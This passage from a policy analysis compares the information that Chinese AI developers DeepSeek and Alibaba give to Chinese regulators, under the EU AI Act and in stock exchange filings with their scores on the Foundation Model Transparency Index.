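Wan and colleagues found that the 13 companies as a group disclosed least about training data, training compute, usage and impact. On data acquisition, DeepSeek and Alibaba score about the same as other companies outside the top three, so an explanation that applies only to China can't account for much of the secrecy about data. The distillation dispute may make Chinese developers more careful about one kind of data, but copyright and competition affect companies in both countries.

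The two Chinese companies differ more from the others in the downstream domain, where they average 7.5 points. The other four companies whose reports the index team wrote average about 14, although Anthropic's score raises that average.

One possible reason for this gap is that Chinese companies report on their services mainly to regulators. If so, regulators would already have some of the missing information, though that would not excuse the companies for withholding it from the public.

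### What Chinese developers tell regulators

The Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. DeepSeek and Alibaba both run public chatbots, so the rules apply to them whether or not they also release weights.

The process has several steps:

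1. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people carries out a security assessment.
2. It files with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*, a summary of a Wired article, explains that the company must show how it avoids 31 categories of risk.
3. The local office forwards the application to the central CAC for approval, after which the service appears in a public registry.
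4. The company displays the model's name and its filing number in the product, according to Digital Policy Alert.
5. If regulators inspect the service later, the company must "explain the source, scale and type of training data", in the translation quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). It must also explain its labelling rules and how its algorithms work.

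*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets out what the assessment should cover. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on technical guidance from February 2024. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, 01.AI and MiniMax helped draft it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, warns that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce its stricter parts.

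The table compares some of its requirements with FMTI indicators on which DeepSeek and Alibaba both scored 0.

| Subject | What the standard requires | What the FMTI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled data | Collection records, and respect for websites that forbid crawling | The crawler's name and how to opt out |
| Bought data | A valid contract and the supplier's assurances about source and quality | The suppliers' names and terms of payment |
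| User data | Records of users' authorisation | The products that supplied the data |
| Annotation rules | Written goals, methods and quality measures | The instructions given to workers |
| Annotators | Safety training, an assessment and separate reviewers | Pay, countries and protections |
| Safety tests | At least 90% of sampled output free of the 31 risks | Results for most of the listed risks, at release |

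A company that follows the standard should therefore have most of the information it needs for the indicators on crawling, user data and instructions to workers. It could get those points by publishing a short extract from its records. Labour conditions are the main exception, because the standard covers whether annotators know the law and label accurately but sets no requirements for their wages, hours or protection from disturbing material. A company that published all its records might still not get the point for labour practices.

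The safety tests are also narrower than their name suggests. The 31 risks include subversion, discrimination, pornography, copyright infringement and privacy violations, but there is no separate category for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Users would learn more from published results than DeepSeek and Alibaba told them about R1 and Qwen 3, but the results would not replace tests for the most dangerous abilities.

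Under the testing guidance in the standard's appendix, a company builds one set of at least 500 questions that its model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer. The second set covers subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups. Publishing both sets would probably earn the FMTI point for explaining what a model refuses to do. It would also show which political questions a company wants its model to answer and which it wants it to refuse.

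### How much of this becomes public

The public registry contains far less. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that when the CAC published its first algorithm filings in August 2022, each was usually one page with six short answers. These filings covered recommendation algorithms, but the Interim Measures require generative AI services to follow the same filing rules. According to Pekingnology's *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, the source of the training data was an optional field in the filing system's manual. A company could leave out the names of both its open and proprietary datasets.

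CGTN's *346 generative AI services registered with China's cyber authority* (2025) reports that DeepSeek was among the 346 services that had completed filing by 31 March 2025. The total had reached 796 by the end of February 2026. People can use the registry to check whether a service has official approval, but not how its developer trained the model.

Officials and others involved in assessing or inspecting a company must keep its commercial secrets confidential, but this duty does not prevent DeepSeek or Alibaba from publishing the same facts themselves.

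The Interim Measures do require some disclosure to the public. A provider must disclose the intended users and uses of its service, a requirement that overlaps with the FMTI's questions about permitted users and uses. DeepSeek and Alibaba already have those points. A provider must also publish how it handles complaints and how long it will take to respond. If DeepSeek applied such a time limit to reports of security flaws, it would fill one of the gaps that lost it points for monitoring.

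### Did DeepSeek's training page answer the labelling rules?

The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies issued the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in March of that year. China began enforcing them on 1 September, according to Caixin Global (2025). The measures require AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one that gives the type of content, the company and an identification number (Gizmochina, 2025).

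DeepSeek published its page on training and algorithms the same day, with a notice about labels. The labelling rules do not require companies to publish their training methods, though the timing makes the page look like a response to those rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China requires providers to describe their labels in the user agreement and include labelling material in their regulatory filings. App stores must check that material, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label.

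The page corresponds much more closely to the national standard's section on transparency. That section requires a company with a public chatbot to tell users about the service's limitations, its models and algorithms in summary, and the personal information it collects. DeepSeek's page covers the first two and refers readers to its privacy policy for the third. An older rule on recommendation algorithms similarly requires companies to disclose an algorithm's basic principles and main operating mechanisms, according to the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, and the first part of DeepSeek's page is called "Basic Principles of DeepSeek Models".

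DeepSeek probably wrote the page at least partly to meet these requirements, since it had helped draft the standard, which was due to take effect two months later. The page mentions users' "right to know" and DeepSeek's wish to help them use the models well, but does not name any regulation as a reason. Chow's *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* also reports DeepSeek's stated aim of helping users, but notes that Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry at the time.

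Stanford CRFM quotes the page as evidence for both of DeepSeek's FMTI points for data processing. The page also contains the list of risks for which DeepSeek has another point. Without these three points, DeepSeek would have scored 29 and its lead over Alibaba would have halved. Chinese disclosure rules may therefore have raised DeepSeek's score, although the FMTI's concepts are largely American. Alibaba has to meet the same standard for its chatbots, so a similar page about Qwen could earn it similar points.

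The page also shows how little a general summary has to contain. DeepSeek says its research team produces the question-and-answer pairs for later training, "manually or automatically", and that a small portion may come from what users type. It does not say how large that portion is or how many people wrote the rest, so the summary is not detailed enough to earn any of the points on human-made or user data.

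Both companies could earn a different point, for explaining how to detect their models' output, because the labelling rules now require their user agreements to describe the labels.

### The EU's training summary

The EU's AI Act requires more public disclosure of training data than Chinese law does. Anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market must publish a summary of the content used to train it. Open source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but not from this one.

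Developers write the summary using a European Commission template, in which they name large public datasets, identify their crawlers and list the website domains from which they took the most material. A proper summary could earn DeepSeek and Alibaba the FMTI points for public datasets and crawling, and should also help with the point for acquisition methods. It would help less with licensed data, since developers do not have to name every supplier, and would not help with the pay or location of annotators.

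Under the Act as enacted in 2024, the duty began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market when the duty began. R1 and Qwen 3 came out before August 2025, so the lack of a summary in the 2025 index did not mean that either company had missed a deadline. Models released after the duty began, such as DeepSeek's V4, do not get the extra time.

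Neither company had signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI when Wan and colleagues wrote their paper. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, but those that don't sign must still publish the summary. Signatories scored slightly higher on the FMTI, mostly in the downstream domain. This is weak evidence that the code increases transparency, because companies that already disclose more may be more willing to sign.

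### What investors learn

Stock exchanges also require disclosure. Z.ai and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. To list there, a company must publish a prospectus with audited accounts and information about its staff, main customers and suppliers. Investors can use it to see how much the company spends on research and how much it depends on a few buyers.

These documents are useful for checking a company's finances, but they don't fit the FMTI's questions well. The index covers the cost of building one model, while accounts normally give spending for the whole company. It also requires the names of the five largest business customers, but a prospectus may describe a customer without naming it. Total headcount would not show how many people work on data or safety.

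Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, but its regulatory filings earned it no points for usage or impact. DeepSeek is privately owned, so it does not have to publish even the company-wide figures that Alibaba gives its shareholders.
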